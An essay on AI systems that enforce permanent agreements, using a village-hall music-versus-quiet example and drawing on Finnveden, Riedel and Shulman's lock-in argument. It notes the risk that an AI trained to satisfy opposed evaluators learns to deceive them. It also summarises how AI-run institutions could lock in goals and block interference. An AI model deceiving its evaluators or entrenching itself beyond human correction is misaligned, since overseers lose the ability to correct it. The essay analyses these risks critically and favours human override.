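The anchor requires the AI to navigate between people's competing values and to protect the process by which it does so, including a rule that no participant can remove another. The compact emerges from training. Pairs of software agents, each representing a real person, evaluate the AI's answers, and the AI learns from an answer only if neither agent ends up worse off. People can withdraw their agents at any time.

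The post proposes four experiments but reports no results from them, so it does not yet provide evidence for its idea. Parshall himself identifies a serious risk that an AI with practice at satisfying opposed evaluators will also become good at deceiving them.

The pairwise test, as the rule for approving changes, can also make the compact's terms permanent even when the designers intended to leave them open. When 60 evenings go to music and 40 to quiet, any change to that split makes somebody worse off. If 25 music households sold their homes to quiet households, an agent for a remaining music household could still block every correction. The AI would go on learning from other questions, but the old division would stay.

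### Institutions that never forget

Terms meant to be permanent have never been fully so when people had to carry them out, because judges reinterpret them, officials ignore them and revolutions end them. If half of all constitutions are gone after 18 years, the average yearly chance of losing one is a little under 4 per cent. At β = 0.9, that chance reduces the value of a "permanent" yearly evening from 10 to about 7.5. A perfectly reliable AI could restore the value to 10, and people might concede more in return. But it would also remove the informal ways people have escaped bad terms.

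Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could make an institution last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has three parts:

- An institution could store its goals without loss. Digital error correction would repair damaged copies, and it could keep copies in many places. It could also preserve whole AI minds to judge situations that the founders never imagined.
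- AI systems could do all the institution's work and keep to those goals. If a system's values might have shifted with experience, the institution could consult a fresh copy with the original values, or take a majority vote among many copies.
- An institution with enough power could stop anyone from interfering with it.

Each part depends on a demanding condition. AI systems must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Developers must know how to reliably give these systems the intended goals, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how. Most of the world's economic and military powers must also agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution would be feasible, and leave open whether anyone would want one.

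The institution might fail to preserve its values, because learning about the world may change what a mind values, as it does in people. It could prevent this by avoiding troubling ideas, or by halting scientific and social progress altogether, but it might then miss knowledge it needed to survive. AI systems that think hard enough about ethics might also all reach similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that avoided such thinking could preserve whatever values they started with.

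An AI that runs a village hall doesn't need such power, but it is much easier to stop, because a court could overrule it or its operator could switch it off. Its terms last only as long as somebody with authority over it allows, so the quiet households who gave up their land would still have to trust that person.

The preserved minds could also create a separate problem by fixing the meaning of a vague term as well as its wording. Norway's 1814 constitution forbids amendments that alter its "spirit". It originally barred Jews from the country, but parliament lifted that ban in 1851, after politicians of the time decided that the change was compatible with the constitution's spirit. A copy of a mind from 1814 might have decided otherwise, and would give the same answer today. Parties who want to keep a principle but let its interpretation change would have to leave the interpreting to people,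 or to an AI that they can update.

### A minority of two

In the earlier example, the quiet households gave their land in exchange for 40 evenings a year. An AI has guaranteed those evenings ever since, and nobody can change the terms without the quiet side's consent. The number of quiet households has since fallen from 40 to two, and the other 98 households want music. The two quiet households now have 20 evenings each, while the music side has about 0.6 per household. The music households offer money, a smaller room and a different hall, but the two refuse every offer.

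Those who refuse may be holding out for more money, which their veto lets them do very effectively, or they may regard the silence as sacred and be unwilling to sell it at any price. An AI can't tell which from the refusal alone, and it would be wrong to treat every principled objector as a bargainer.

If the two households are among those who gave the land, the case for keeping the promise is strong. They can't undo that sacrifice, and the village still has the land. Jefferson would have pointed out that almost none of the music households agreed to the deal, but they hold their concerts on that land.

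Madison's test can limit what they owe. Suppose that renting a similar plot would cost the village the equivalent of 15 evenings a year. When there were 40 quiet households, the 40 guaranteed evenings were just their proportional share. Two households would have a proportional share of two, so the guarantee now gives them 38 more than that. On this test, the village still owes them for the land, but 17 evenings would be enough, two as their share and 15 in place of rent.

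Cutting the guarantee to 17 without warning would harm more than these two households. Every other group with a permanent promise would learn that such promises can be broken when they become inconvenient. If those groups expected even a 5 per cent chance of cancellation each year, they would value a yearly evening at about 6.9 instead of 10, and would concede less in future deals. That is a reason to write the exception into the original deal, when neither side knows how the numbers will change. An expiry date would have been simpler, but the quiet households might then have kept their land.

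A better guarantee would have promised all 40 evenings for as long as any of the original donors lived in the village. After that, it would have covered only the evenings the remaining group needed to continue its practice. An outside arbiter would have settled disputes about need and set compensation for the other evenings. The last members could then have refused to sell the evenings they needed, but they couldn't have kept all 40.

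If the deal contains no such exception, I would not want the AI to invent one, and its designers should not want that either, because an enforcer that can decide when one promise has become unreasonable can do the same for any promise. In the case of a village hall, the music households can accept the loss or build somewhere else. Where keeping such a promise could lead to deaths, a court or legislature should be able to override it and compensate the people who relied on it.

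The terms also need to cover what happens after the two are gone. Otherwise an AI that follows the terms exactly will keep the hall silent and empty for 40 evenings a year.
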